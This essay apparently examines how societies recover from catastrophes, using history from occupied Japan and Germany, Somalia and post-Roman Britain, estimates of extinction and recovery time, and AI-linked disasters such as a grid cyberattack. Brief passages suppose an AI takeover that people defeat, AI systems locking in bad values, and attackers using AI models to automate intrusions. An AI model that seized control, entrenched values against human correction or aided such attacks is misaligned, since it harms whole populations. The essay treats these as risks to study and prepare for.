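In Japan, the American occupiers gave orders to the existing government's ministries, and Japanese officials carried them out. The emperor kept his throne but lost his political power. The occupiers barred about 200,000 people from public life, the great majority of them military officers, but kept most civil servants in their jobs. The police, schools, courts and tax offices therefore kept working while the occupiers rewrote the constitution and broke up large landholdings.

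Germany had a harder time, because the Allies abolished its central government and divided the country into four zones. Local administration carried on under mayors whom the Allies appointed, and the civil code of 1900 still governed contracts and property. The occupiers dismissed many Nazi officials, but a large number later returned to public service, a moral compromise that kept experienced administrators in government. For three years the country lacked a currency that people trusted, so farmers and shopkeepers hoarded goods or bartered them for cigarettes. When the western Allies introduced the Deutsche Mark in June 1948, the hoarded goods reappeared in shop windows almost overnight, because their owners could now sell them for money they trusted.

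At first the Allied occupiers held back West Germany's recovery. By 1947, according to the EBRD, industrial production had returned to its prewar level in most of Europe, but not in Germany, where the Allies capped output to limit its ability to make war. They lifted the caps once new European institutions, such as the shared control of coal and steel agreed in 1951, had somewhat reassured Germany's neighbours.

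American aid helped western Europe recover, but less than is often thought. Between 1948 and 1951 the Marshall Plan provided more than $13 billion, 90 per cent of it as grants, which equalled about 2 per cent of the recipients' combined output. Europeans funded the vast majority of investment in those years from their own savings. The aid mattered mainly because it supplied dollars for imports such as cotton, food and fuel, which removed bottlenecks that domestic savings could not. Recipient governments proposed the projects, which they could do only because they had officials able to plan and account for them.

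Japan and West Germany are also exceptional. The EBRD compared the quality of democratic institutions in the five years before and after each war, and found a large change in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Just over half of those changes were improvements, including those in Japan and West Germany. A government planning for recovery from an AI-assisted war should not assume that defeat or disaster will improve its institutions, because they usually stay much the same and have less money.

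### Somalia without a central state

Somalia's central government fell in January 1991, when rebels drove out the dictator Siad Barre. Rival militias then fought over the capital, Mogadishu, and no successor controlled the country. Famine and disease killed more than 200,000 people over the next two years.

Some institutions outlasted the state. Clan elders kept settling disputes under customary law, which makes a whole kinship group liable for compensation when a member injures someone. Traders kept accepting the old banknotes, although no central bank backed them any longer. Telephone companies paid for their own guards, made agreements with local clans and offered some of the cheapest calls in Africa.

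In his 2007 article *Better Off Stateless*, the economist Peter Leeson argued that Somalis were on the whole better off without their government. He compared 18 measures of welfare from the last years of Barre's rule with the same measures more than a decade later. Fourteen improved, one did not change and three got worse. The table gives some of the measures.

| | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
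| Life expectancy | 46.0 years | 48.5 years |
| Deaths in infancy, per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| People in extreme poverty | 60% | 43% |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 13% | 7.5% |
| Income per person | $836 | $600 |

Leeson argued that Barre's government had been so predatory, taking land, printing money and bombing its own cities, that Somalis were better off without it. He did not claim that having no state is ideal. He also thought the earlier income figure was too high, because it included military spending and foreign aid that did ordinary people little good.

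The comparison has several weaknesses. It skips the years from 1991 to 1999, which leaves out the famine and the worst of the fighting, and the civil war had already begun during its starting period. Health was also improving in many poor countries at the time because vaccines and medicines had become cheaper. In Somalia, foreign agencies delivered much of the care, and relatives abroad sent home large sums, so Somalis were still benefiting from institutions, many of them in other countries. The economist Benjamin Powell and two co-authors answered part of this objection by comparing Somalia with other African countries, and found that its relative position had also improved. The figures for both periods are rough, because nobody could count Somalia's population properly.

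The fall in schooling may be the most important number in the table for a country trying to rebuild. An aid agency's clinic can lower infant deaths within a year or two, but a country that sends fewer than one child in ten to school will be short of nurses and engineers 20 years later. The improvement also did not protect Somalis from the next disaster. In 2011 drought struck a region where the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab restricted foreign aid, and about 258,000 people died.

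The political scientist Ken Menkhaus, who studied Somalia during these years, explained why the disorder lasted so long after most of the fighting had died down. Some warlords and businessmen profited from it. Others would have preferred a state in principle, but had learned to manage without one and feared that a rival clan would capture it and use it against them, as Barre's clan had done. Keeping the present arrangements was a reasonable precaution for them, even though the country stayed poor.

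Thirty-five years after the state collapsed, much of Somalia has only partly regained a government. The country has had an internationally recognised federal government since 2012, and creditors agreed in December 2023 to cancel most of its foreign debt. But in 2025 the government still collected taxes worth only about 3 per cent of the country's output and relied on an African Union force of close to 12,000 for much of its security. Al-Shabaab retook towns north of Mogadishu that it had lost in 2022. The American government estimates that the group raises more than $100 million a year, mostly through extortion. In December 2025 residents of the capital elected local councils by direct vote for the first time in over 50 years, although the main opposition parties boycotted the election.

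### Britain after Roman rule

The loss of Roman institutions set back ordinary technology in Britain for centuries. For more than 300 years the Roman state had taxed Britain's farms and paid soldiers in coin. Soldiers spent their pay in markets, and farmers sold food there to get coins for their taxes. The regular supply of new coins stopped soon after 400, and the empire lost control of Britain in 409 or 410. Towns and workshops then lost much of the demand that had supported them, because there was no army to pay and few coins were in use.

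Archaeologists can trace the results. Before 400, large potteries in Oxfordshire and the New Forest sold wheel-made bowls across southern Britain, and even modest farms used them. The potteries closed within a few decades. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins points out in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that the potter's wheel then vanished from Britain for nearly 300 years, along with tiled roofs and new buildings of mortared stone. People left the towns or lived among their ruins. Kings in England did not strike their own gold coins until the early seventh century, and silver coins became common only at the end of that century.

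Ward-Perkins argues that after Roman rule ended, Britain's economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came, when southern Britons already used coins and wheel-made pots. He blames specialisation. Under Roman rule a family bought its pots from a factory 50 miles away, so villages no longer had potters, and when the factory closed no one nearby could take over. A potter's wheel is simple to build, but there were no longer enough customers to keep a skilled potter in work, and within a generation the skill was lost too. A modern town is more vulnerable than a Romano-British village because it could not replace its own electrical transformers or most of its medicines.

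Researchers still dispute how sudden the break was. At Chedworth in Gloucestershire, archaeologists have dated a mosaic floor in a country house to after 424, so at least one rich family could still hire skilled craftsmen. Excavators at the Roman town of Wroxeter reported that people built and used large timber buildings well into the sixth century, although the archaeologist Alan Lane has argued that the evidence for them is weak. In the same period, people at Tintagel, on the Cornish coast, were importing wine and fine tableware from the Mediterranean. Pollen preserved in lakes and bogs suggests that farmers kept most of the lowlands clear of forest.

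In a study published in 2025, Christopher Loveluck and colleagues measured metal pollution in layers of river sediment at Aldborough in Yorkshire, once a Roman town. They found that iron and lead working continued after Roman rule ended and even grew until about 550, then fell sharply, possibly because of plague. This is one site in the north, close to ore, so it does not overturn the evidence from the southern potteries. But it suggests that a region could keep an industry going without the empire if it had the raw materials and enough buyers nearby.

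The strongest conclusions therefore concern coins, towns and mass-produced goods, all of which depended on the state or on long-distance trade. Farming depended much less on either and carried on. Rome gave Britain no help because the western empire was itself breaking up, and the last western emperor was deposed in 476.

### Whether ordinary people gain from collapse

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, takes a more favourable view of state collapse in his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*. He uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people control others' labour and resources by force. He argues that many ancient states were closer to protection rackets than to public services, so their fall often left ordinary people freer, less heavily taxed and better fed. The surviving accounts come mostly from members of the elite, who lost the most, so they may give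 too dark a picture.

Skeletons give Kemp's argument some support. He notes that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome, and height is a fair guide to how well someone ate as a child. In Britain, men's average height rose from about 169 centimetres in the Roman period to about 172 in the centuries after. A family that no longer handed over part of its harvest to pay an army could eat it instead. Somalia under Barre also fits the argument.

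But bones are better evidence about the people who survived a collapse than about the whole population before it. If a third of the people starve and the rest share the land, the next generation may be taller, just as English wages rose after the Black Death. In Britain, some of the extra height may also have arrived with migrants. Genetic research published in 2022 found that about three-quarters of the ancestry of people buried in eastern and southern England in the early Middle Ages came from across the North Sea. Height also isn't evidence of how often people were robbed or enslaved.

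Kemp expects a collapse today to be far worse than past ones, because most people no longer know how to feed themselves and states have nuclear weapons. His history is still useful for deciding what a society should try to regain. If an AI catastrophe brought down a brutal government, restoring that government would count as recovery by some measures, but the people who had lived under it might reasonably want something else.

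### Order from within and from outside

Somaliland, the north-western part of Somalia, declared independence in 1991 and built a working government with very little foreign help. Clan elders met for months in the town of Borama in 1993, agreed on a president and a parliament with a chamber for the elders, and persuaded many militiamen to hand over their heavy weapons. Because other countries did not recognise Somaliland, it could not borrow from the World Bank or receive much direct aid. The political scientist Nicholas Eubank argued in 2012 that this helped, since the new government had to ask merchants for money and give them a say in return. Somaliland has since held several competitive elections, and opposition candidates have won the presidency and taken office peacefully.

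Somaliland also had advantages that other collapsed states may lack, including a port, a livestock trade and elders whose authority Barre had failed to destroy. It fell back into internal war from 1994 to 1996, and in 2023 it lost much of its east to clans that wanted to rejoin Somalia. Its example shows that people can rebuild a state themselves when enough of them accept the same mediators, but not how to create such mediators where none have survived.

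Outsiders can supply money and troops much faster than they can build trust. Differences in foreign aid explain only 10 per cent of the variation in how long countries took to recover from wars, according to the EBRD. That calculation covers only countries that recovered within 25 years, so it cannot show whether any of them would have failed to recover without aid. The United States spent $145 billion on rebuilding Afghanistan, and an international coalition spent $220 billion in Iraq, both with poor economic results. The EBRD attributes these results partly to a lack of lasting peace and of local administrators who could use the money well. In Iraq, the occupiers made both problems worse in 2003 when they disbanded the army and dismissed tens of thousands of ruling-party members from their jobs, including many teachers and engineers. In Japan after the Second World War, the US occupation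 authorities had kept the civil service and worked through it.

An outside power strong enough to restore order can also refuse to leave. The Americans ended their occupation of most of Japan in 1952, and the western Allies ended theirs in West Germany in 1955. Occupation was expensive, and the occupiers wanted both countries as allies against the Soviet Union, so they had reasons to leave. But the Japanese and the West Germans had no armies to force them out, and they regained self-government because the occupiers decided to return it.

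## Damage to the whole world at once

Japan and West Germany, like nearly every other modern society described so far, recovered while farms, factories and banks elsewhere still worked. Japan's refugees waited in towns that had not been bombed, people from Kobe found jobs in Osaka, and even Somalis had foreign clinics and money from relatives abroad. A nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the failure of power grids on every continent could take away such help, and no modern society has had to recover without it.

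### Help from undamaged places

People are especially hard to replace. Migrants refilled Venice within 25 years of the Black Death, but England, which had to rely mostly on births, had still not recovered by 1500. The world as a whole can grow only through births. If a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people, the remaining eight million would need about 350 years to become eight billion again at 2 per cent growth a year, close to the fastest the world's population has ever grown. At 1 per cent they would need about 700 years. An industrial economy can manage with far fewer people, since the world had only about one billion when Britain industrialised. But at these rates, reaching even one billion would take between 240 and 490 years.

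Outside suppliers also let a damaged country replace equipment before it has rebuilt the factories that make it. A country that loses its large electrical transformers can order new ones from abroad. If every country lost them, somebody would have to use whatever generators and spare parts had survived to restart a transformer factory, which itself runs on electricity. Steel, medicines and computer chips depend on one another in similar ways.

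A global catastrophe would probably damage some places less than others. In an analysis of whether a collapse could lead to extinction, Rodriguez writes that it is extremely difficult to think of a disaster that would do the same damage everywhere. A nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, might make farming impossible in the Northern Hemisphere but not in all of the Southern. But a lightly damaged country might not be able to help the rest. New Zealand grows far more food than its people eat, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its petrol and diesel. If those imports stopped, it could feed outsiders only if it found another way to run its tractors and ships.

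Widespread use of AI may make the damage more even across the world. If a few AI systems run power and payment networks in most countries, one fault or attack could disable all those networks on the same day, including in places that no bomb or disease would have reached.

### Surviving the first years

People can rebuild only if enough of them survive the first years after the disaster. Rodriguez judges how likely each of three cases is to cause human extinction within about a generation.

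| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse at all. If it did, the survivors could live for one to ten years on the food and goods left behind, and use that time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. They might not learn fast enough. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves. She thinks at least a tenth of the farmers who survived the disaster could carry on farming, which would mean more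 than 50 million people.

Rodriguez is optimistic about the worse cases largely because survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. Repopulating the world might take only 100 to 1,000 people, so one surviving group could be enough. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same risk, the chance of extinction would rise to 45 per cent, although she doubts that groups that large would die out so often.

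The calculation treats the groups' fates as independent, and Rodriguez warns that it understates the danger if they are not. If an engineered disease had a 5 per cent chance of eventually reaching every group and killing everyone, the chance of extinction would be at least 5 per cent, however many groups there were. She also worries that groups might avoid one another for fear of infection and so become too small to last. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

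### Rodriguez's estimate of recovery time

Survivors might avoid extinction and still never regain modern technology. Rodriguez examined this possibility in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later. She assumed that survivors start out as hunter-gatherers, having lost farming as well as industry.

She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently once the climate had settled after the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago, which suggests it does not require rare luck. Industry is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire or China under the Song dynasty came close to industrializing, and that bad luck held them back. Others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, educated inventors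 and a culture that rewarded them.

We have only our own history to judge from, so Rodriguez makes two guesses about how long industry takes to appear after farming. The first is an average of 10,000 years, roughly what it took us. For the second, she assumes that we were lucky and that industry would appear that early in only one of ten re-runs of history, which makes the average wait 90,000 years.

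But survivors would not start from nothing, so she estimates how much faster or slower they would recover because of what they inherited. A factor of 2 means recovery takes half as long.

| What survivors inherit | Factor |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Knowledge, mostly in books | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth, thanks to better hygiene and medicine | 1.1 to 3 |
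| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All factors multiplied together | About 3 to 90 |

Dividing the 10,000 years by these combined factors gives her best guess, that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing the 90,000 years gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, norms and values, the factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. She argues that these can outlast buildings, as religious traditions have for millennia. But Britain lost its Roman institutions within a few decades, and Somalia has still not fully rebuilt its state. If survivors inherited no useful institutions and the other factors stayed the same, the slow end of the pessimistic range would rise from 33,000 years to about 165,000.

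### From recovery time to the chance of recovery

Rodriguez then asks whether people would still exist by the time they could have recovered. She takes her rates of natural extinction from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who inferred them from how long humans have already survived. The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, has lasted so long that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 870,000. If the chance is exactly that and never changes, then:

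chance of surviving *t* years = exp(−*t* / 870,000)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also made more cautious estimates, based on our own species having existed for at least 200,000 years. By that measure, the yearly chance is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The table applies all three limits to the ends of Rodriguez's two ranges.

| Years needed to recover | Chance of surviving at 1 in 870,000 | At 1 in 87,000 | At 1 in 14,000 |
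|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |
| 3,700 | 99.6% | 96% | 77% |
| 33,000 | 96% | 68% | 9% |

The first column of percentages nearly matches Rodriguez's conclusion that humanity would have a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovering. Her lower figure is 97 rather than 96, apparently because she used a recovery time of about 30,000 years instead of 33,000. The gap is much wider at the highest extinction rate, where her table gives 32 per cent for the slowest recovery and the formula above gives 9. Her figure fits a second formula that treats the recovery time as uncertain. If it varies randomly around an average of *T* years, the chance that recovery comes before extinction is 14,000 / (14,000 + *T*), or 32 per cent when *T* is 30,000. The result is higher because recovery could come earlier than average, and so before extinction.

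Both formulas assume that survivors will eventually rebuild unless an asteroid, a supervolcano or some similar natural event wipes them out first. They leave out the risk of another war and the possibility that survivors go on farming for as long as the species lasts and never industrialise. A 5 per cent chance that they never industrialise would lower the range from 97–99.99 per cent to about 92–95 per cent. The figure of 99.99 per cent therefore shows that natural extinction within a century is very unlikely, but provides little evidence about whether people could rebuild.

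Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. MacAskill puts the chance that civilisation would regain today's technology at well over 95 per cent, even if 99.9 per cent of people died. Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely but does not rule it out. Their agreement with Rodriguez is weaker evidence than independent conclusions would be, because she drew on conversations with Belfield and had guidance from MacAskill on the larger project. Rodriguez now thinks technological stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft.

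### Prehistoric population declines

Archaeologists can estimate how long populations took to recover before modern states existed to help them. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) gathered radiocarbon dates from 16 regions over 30,000 years. More people leave more charcoal, bone and other datable remains, so the number of dates from a period roughly indicates how many people lived then. They looked for downturns, periods in which a region had clearly fewer dates than expected from its long-term growth.

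The 154 downturns identified had a median length of 98 years. About 31 per cent lasted 50 years or less, another 31 per cent lasted between 100 and 500 years, and 29 downturns lasted more than 500. Only about a third of all the downturns cut activity by more than half.

These lengths run only until a population was no longer clearly below its expected path, not until it had fully recovered. In 86 per cent of cases, activity was still lower at that point than before the downturn began. The median recovery, by the researchers' measure, was nearly four-fifths of the loss. Often another downturn began before the region had made up the rest.

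Regions with more frequent downturns tended to lose less in each one and regain more of what they lost. Riris and colleagues suggest that people adapted through repeated exposure. If so, industrial societies may be less prepared, because they have never had to recover from a worldwide collapse. But the evidence for adaptation is only a correlation, and Stone Age farmers and herders had much simpler economies to restore.

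The prehistoric record also shares a weakness with the bombing studies, because each downturn was regional. When activity picked up again, we cannot tell from the dates alone whether the survivors' descendants had multiplied or newcomers had arrived from a region that was doing better.

### Fuel, metals, seeds and skills

Earlier societies industrialised using the coal and ores that were easiest to reach, much of which are now gone. Rodriguez argues that enough remains for at least one more attempt at industrialising. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as Great Britain produced in 1850. Because it is a surface mine, people could work it without advanced equipment. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood and melt down scrap metal from abandoned cities.

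Wyoming's coal would help people living nearby, but survivors in New Zealand or southern Chile would need coal of their own or ships to fetch it. Other sources of energy can start an economy more easily than they can run a modern one. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, a little over half the energy one American uses. Some chemicals would also be harder to make. Miners have already taken most of the sulphur from the easily reached volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, using more complex chemistry. Rodriguez is much less sure that resources would last through several collapses.

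Farmers would need seeds as well as land. Many modern crops are hybrids whose seeds do not reliably produce plants as good as their parents, so survivors would have to find older varieties, perhaps in one of the world's seed vaults. For fertiliser they could use manure, wood ash and crushed bones. Rodriguez thinks that with good methods one farm worker could then feed five other people, who would be free to do something else. But a village that grows barely enough to eat can't risk part of a harvest on testing a new method, even if it would eventually feed more people. She lists this trap among the ways she might be wrong.

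Books would help people avoid having to rediscover everything. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, some 80,000 of them in countries that are unlikely to take part in a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Small groups may still lose skills that nobody can learn from a page, as in Henrich's model. Having an example to copy is not always enough either. The Pantheon remained standing after the Romans, but builders largely lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824. Surviving tools may be more useful than monuments. The first accurate metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to produce, but a machinist who finds one in a ruined workshop can use it to cut many more.

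### A changed climate and repeated shocks

Rodriguez has become less confident since writing her draft, mainly because of climate. She expects farming to return quickly because it arose quickly in several places after the last ice age, but those farmers had a mild and stable climate. Extreme warming could make farming much harder, and temperatures might not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. If recovery had to wait 200,000 years, humanity would have about a 79 per cent chance of avoiding natural extinction until then, even at the lowest of the three rates. A nuclear winter is a smaller obstacle to the return of farming, because survivors would need to live without ordinary farming for a decade at most.

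New disasters could also interrupt the rebuilding, as repeated plagues did in England. In a simple example, recovery takes 500 years without a serious setback, and each setback destroys all progress so far. If setbacks strike at random, once every 500 years on average, recovery would take about 860 years on average. If they strike once every 100 years on average, it would take about 14,700. Real setbacks would rarely destroy everything, but the example shows how a modest rise in the number of wars or epidemics could delay recovery by much longer than each one lasts. MacAskill has modelled the related danger that a recovered society builds advanced AI and faces the same risks again.

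### What survivors can learn from their own survival

Humanity's long record of survival is also hard to rely on because only survivors can study it. If 100 worlds each suffered a disaster with an even chance of killing everyone, about 50 would still have historians afterwards, and all of those historians would find that their species had survived everything so far. They might conclude that their species was hardy, even though it had survived by chance.

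This problem is less serious for the history of cities and states, because outsiders remain to record the failures. People elsewhere kept writing after the plague, so we know that Narbonne never regained its importance. The problem is more serious for the industrial revolution, because nobody in a world that never industrialised would be writing about industrial recovery. That industrialisation happened once therefore tells us little about how likely it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this kind of bias is unlikely to affect their limits on natural extinction, but they don't say the same of dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological war.

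### Whether good government would return

A society could regain its technology and still be a much worse place to live. Belfield thinks that the kind of political and ethical system that would dominate a recovered world matters more than whether recovery is possible. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies, and that democracy is more widespread today than we should expect if history ran again. He also expects people to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas after a catastrophe. Beckstead similarly suggests that a disaster could stall or reverse social progress, especially if it struck important regions and left authoritarian states relatively stronger.

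OscarD (2026) answers these arguments in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, and argues that a nuclear war would devastate Russia, China and much of the Middle East as well as the United States and Europe. Australia, New Zealand and the south of South America, which are unusually democratic, would probably suffer least, so democracies might make up a larger share of the surviving states than they do now. OscarD based the list of safe regions partly on answers from AI chatbots, but also cites a study in which Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu were judged the island nations most likely to cope with a sudden loss of sunlight. The argument applies to nuclear winter, but an engineered pandemic could spread in a quite different pattern.

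The evidence on whether democracy was a historical accident is weaker. OscarD asked the AI model Claude to score 74 past civilisations, and found about four in which democracy seems to have arisen independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. That is about one in 18. If each of 36 isolated societies had the same chance of becoming a democracy, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86 per cent. But OscarD calls this weak evidence, because it is hard to say which past societies were democratic or which of them learned from others.

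One democracy among 36 societies might also make little difference if a dictatorship industrialised first and conquered the rest. OscarD thinks democracies would have the advantage, because open political institutions help economies grow in the long run. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* likewise suggests that a fairly humane culture might emerge again as civilisation matures. Both cite *Why Nations Fail*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. History only partly supports this idea. Britain had a parliament and independent courts when it industrialised, but only a few per cent of its people could vote. China has since industrialised very quickly under one-party rule.

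Democracy may also help people get through the disaster itself. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a review of research on collapse, reports that societies where more people took part in decisions tended to recover better from catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. OscarD expects groups that cooperate to outlast groups that live by looting, at least after the first few years.

Memory of democracy also matters, and it depends on how long recovery takes. OscarD expects Australians and New Zealanders to remember democracy and want it back if rebuilding takes tens or hundreds of years, but is less sure about thousands. Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery could take less or more than 1,000 years. Her pessimistic guess is at least 1,000 years, long enough for people to remember elections only as distant history. OscarD also expects moral values to end up about as good as they are now,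 but is uncertain about both predictions. That seems a fair reading of such limited evidence, which gives no reason to be confident in the pessimists' view either.

Even if good values would eventually return, they might return too late. In a comment on OscarD's essay, the researcher David Denkenberger points out that a damaged world might be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian government, which could make its rule permanent. He adds that people with temporarily worse values might build advanced AI and pass those values on to it, and the AI could keep them in place. Suppose a harsh military government rules after a collapse, and people left to themselves would replace it with a democracy in year 350. If the government builds such an AI in year 320, the democracy may never come.

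## AI catastrophes that leave people in charge

Many AI catastrophes would do less damage than the worldwide collapses Rodriguez studied, and people would still make the decisions afterwards. Four examples are a cyberattack that cuts off electricity across a large area, a pandemic someone engineers with AI's help, a nuclear war that AI helps to start, and an attempted AI takeover that people defeat after heavy losses. The table shows how the six conditions of rebound apply to each.

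| | Long blackout | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Defeated takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the shock ended? | Only if the attackers cannot get back in | Only if the disease stops spreading | The explosions end, but smoke may block sunlight for years | Only if no dangerous copy is still running |
| Did enough people survive? | Yes, if water and food arrive in time | Depends on how deadly the disease is | Probably, but famine may kill more people than the bombs | Probably |
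| Did know-how survive? | Yes | Mostly, except in rare trades | Mostly, outside the bombed cities | Less so where AI had taken over the work |
| Do institutions work? | Under strain within days | Short of staff | Badly damaged in the countries at war | Yes, but leaders may keep emergency powers |
| Can undamaged places help? | Yes, if the blackout is regional | Only if they keep the disease out | Yes, if they can feed themselves | Yes, unless they shut down their own networks too |
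| Do people still decide? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The blackout harms neither people nor buildings at first, which makes it seem the mildest of the four. The harm grows each day the power stays off, because nearly everything else in a modern city needs electricity.

### A cyberattack on the power grid

Attackers already use AI to break into computer systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI developer disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points. In a competition, an AI system working alone found 77 per cent of the security flaws the organisers had planted in real software. AI systems have become more capable since then. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws first, and the report's experts were unsure whether AI had made cyberattacks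 more frequent or more severe overall.

Rich countries have little experience of long blackouts. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal left millions of people unable to take a train or pay by card (Müller, 2025, *After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, is Germany prepared*), but it lasted only hours. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues noted in *What happens during a blackout*, a study for the German parliament, that recent outages in Europe and North America had been local and had lasted a week at most, but had still threatened public order and caused billions of euros of damage. TAB, the parliament's technology assessment office, warned that a long and widespread outage would affect every part of the country's critical infrastructure and make it nearly impossible to prevent the whole of society from collapsing.

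Services fail at different times because some have batteries, tanks or stocks to draw on. The times below are rough and vary a lot by place.

| Time without power | What fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Trains, lifts, card payments, cash machines, petrol pumps | They have no supply of their own |
| Hours | Mobile phones and internet | Batteries at the masts run down |
| One to three days | Tap water, sewage disposal, chilled food | Water towers empty and pumps cannot refill them |
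| One to four days | Hospitals, emergency radio, control rooms | Their generators run out of fuel |
| A few days to two weeks | Food in shops, then in most homes | Deliveries have stopped |
| A few months | National food stocks | Farms and factories cannot replace them |

These failures make one another worse. A hospital with three days of diesel soon needs more, but the depot cannot load a tanker without electricity and the dispatcher cannot phone the driver, who may be out looking for water for his family. The crews repairing the grid need the same diesel and phone network. A few generators at fuel depots could therefore keep many hospitals and waterworks running.

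Shops can still take cash, but a family with 40 euros in notes can buy food for only a day or two. A village shop owner might write down what each customer owes, but a supermarket whose tills have stopped and whose staff don't know the customers may close with food still on its shelves.

Water is harder to bring in than food because people need more of it by weight. A city of one million people needs about three million litres a day for drinking alone, enough to fill 100 large tankers. It also needs roughly 500 tonnes of dry food a day, or 20 lorry loads. An army could probably supply one such city, but supplying 50 would take 5,000 tanker loads of water a day, with fuel in short supply.

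The closest past case is Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria cut off the whole island's electricity in September 2017. The power company needed almost 11 months to reconnect everyone. The government officially estimates that the storm and its aftermath killed 2,975 people, about one in 1,100 residents. Well over 100,000 people left. Society did not collapse, because ships and aircraft brought fuel, food, generators and repair crews from the mainland United States. TAB's warning therefore seems most plausible for a blackout so large that nobody outside it can supply the people inside.

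### Large transformers and the pace of repair

How long a blackout lasts depends mainly on what the attackers damage. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the power companies restored it within hours by sending staff to the substations to work the switches by hand. But code can also wreck machinery, as the computer worm Stuxnet did when it destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

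Large transformers are the worst equipment to lose. They raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission or lower it again near the customer. Manufacturers build them to order, and the biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation that served Silicon Valley. Repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million, even though the region was rich and its neighbours were unharmed.

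A utility that needs new transformers today may wait for years. The average wait rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. By mid-2025 American buyers were waiting 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, according to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. In May 2026 pv magazine put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, which advises the American government, lists new data centres among the causes, alongside new renewable power plants, so building AI's infrastructure has made the grid slower to repair.

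However, much of the wait is time spent behind other customers' orders. In an emergency, governments could ask manufacturers to supply the stricken region first, or could take units that others had ordered.

Suppose an attack wrecks 120 large transformers in one region. The region has 20 spares and borrows 20 more from its neighbours, so it has to wait for 80 new ones. If it goes to the front of the queue, and factories deliver eight a month after the first six months, it will have all 80 after 16 months. Engineers would reconnect waterworks and hospitals first, so the most dangerous period would be shorter. Now suppose the attack does the same damage in five regions. None can lend its spares, so together they need 500 new transformers. On the same schedule, the last would arrive after almost six years.

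E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* cites an estimate that imports supply 80 per cent of the large high-voltage transformers bought in the United States. A blackout becomes a worldwide disaster roughly when the foreign factories that make them shut down too, even if many countries still have electricity.

### Attacks during the repairs

These repair times assume that the attack is over. An attacker with capable AI might strike again as soon as power returned, and the first condition of rebound would fail. In the single-region example, factories deliver eight transformers a month. If the attacker wrecks 12 more every three months, the region gains a net four a month and needs 20 months of deliveries instead of ten. If the attacker wrecks 24 every three months, the region makes no progress.

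Ukraine has had to repair its grid under repeated attack, though mostly from missiles and drones. Russia began bombarding the country's power stations and substations in October 2022 and hit some of them again after engineers repaired them. In the spring of 2024 Russia knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. The country kept going by rationing power, importing electricity and installing equipment donated by other countries. A society can apparently survive repeated attacks on its grid for years, but Ukraine had neighbours whose grids were safe.

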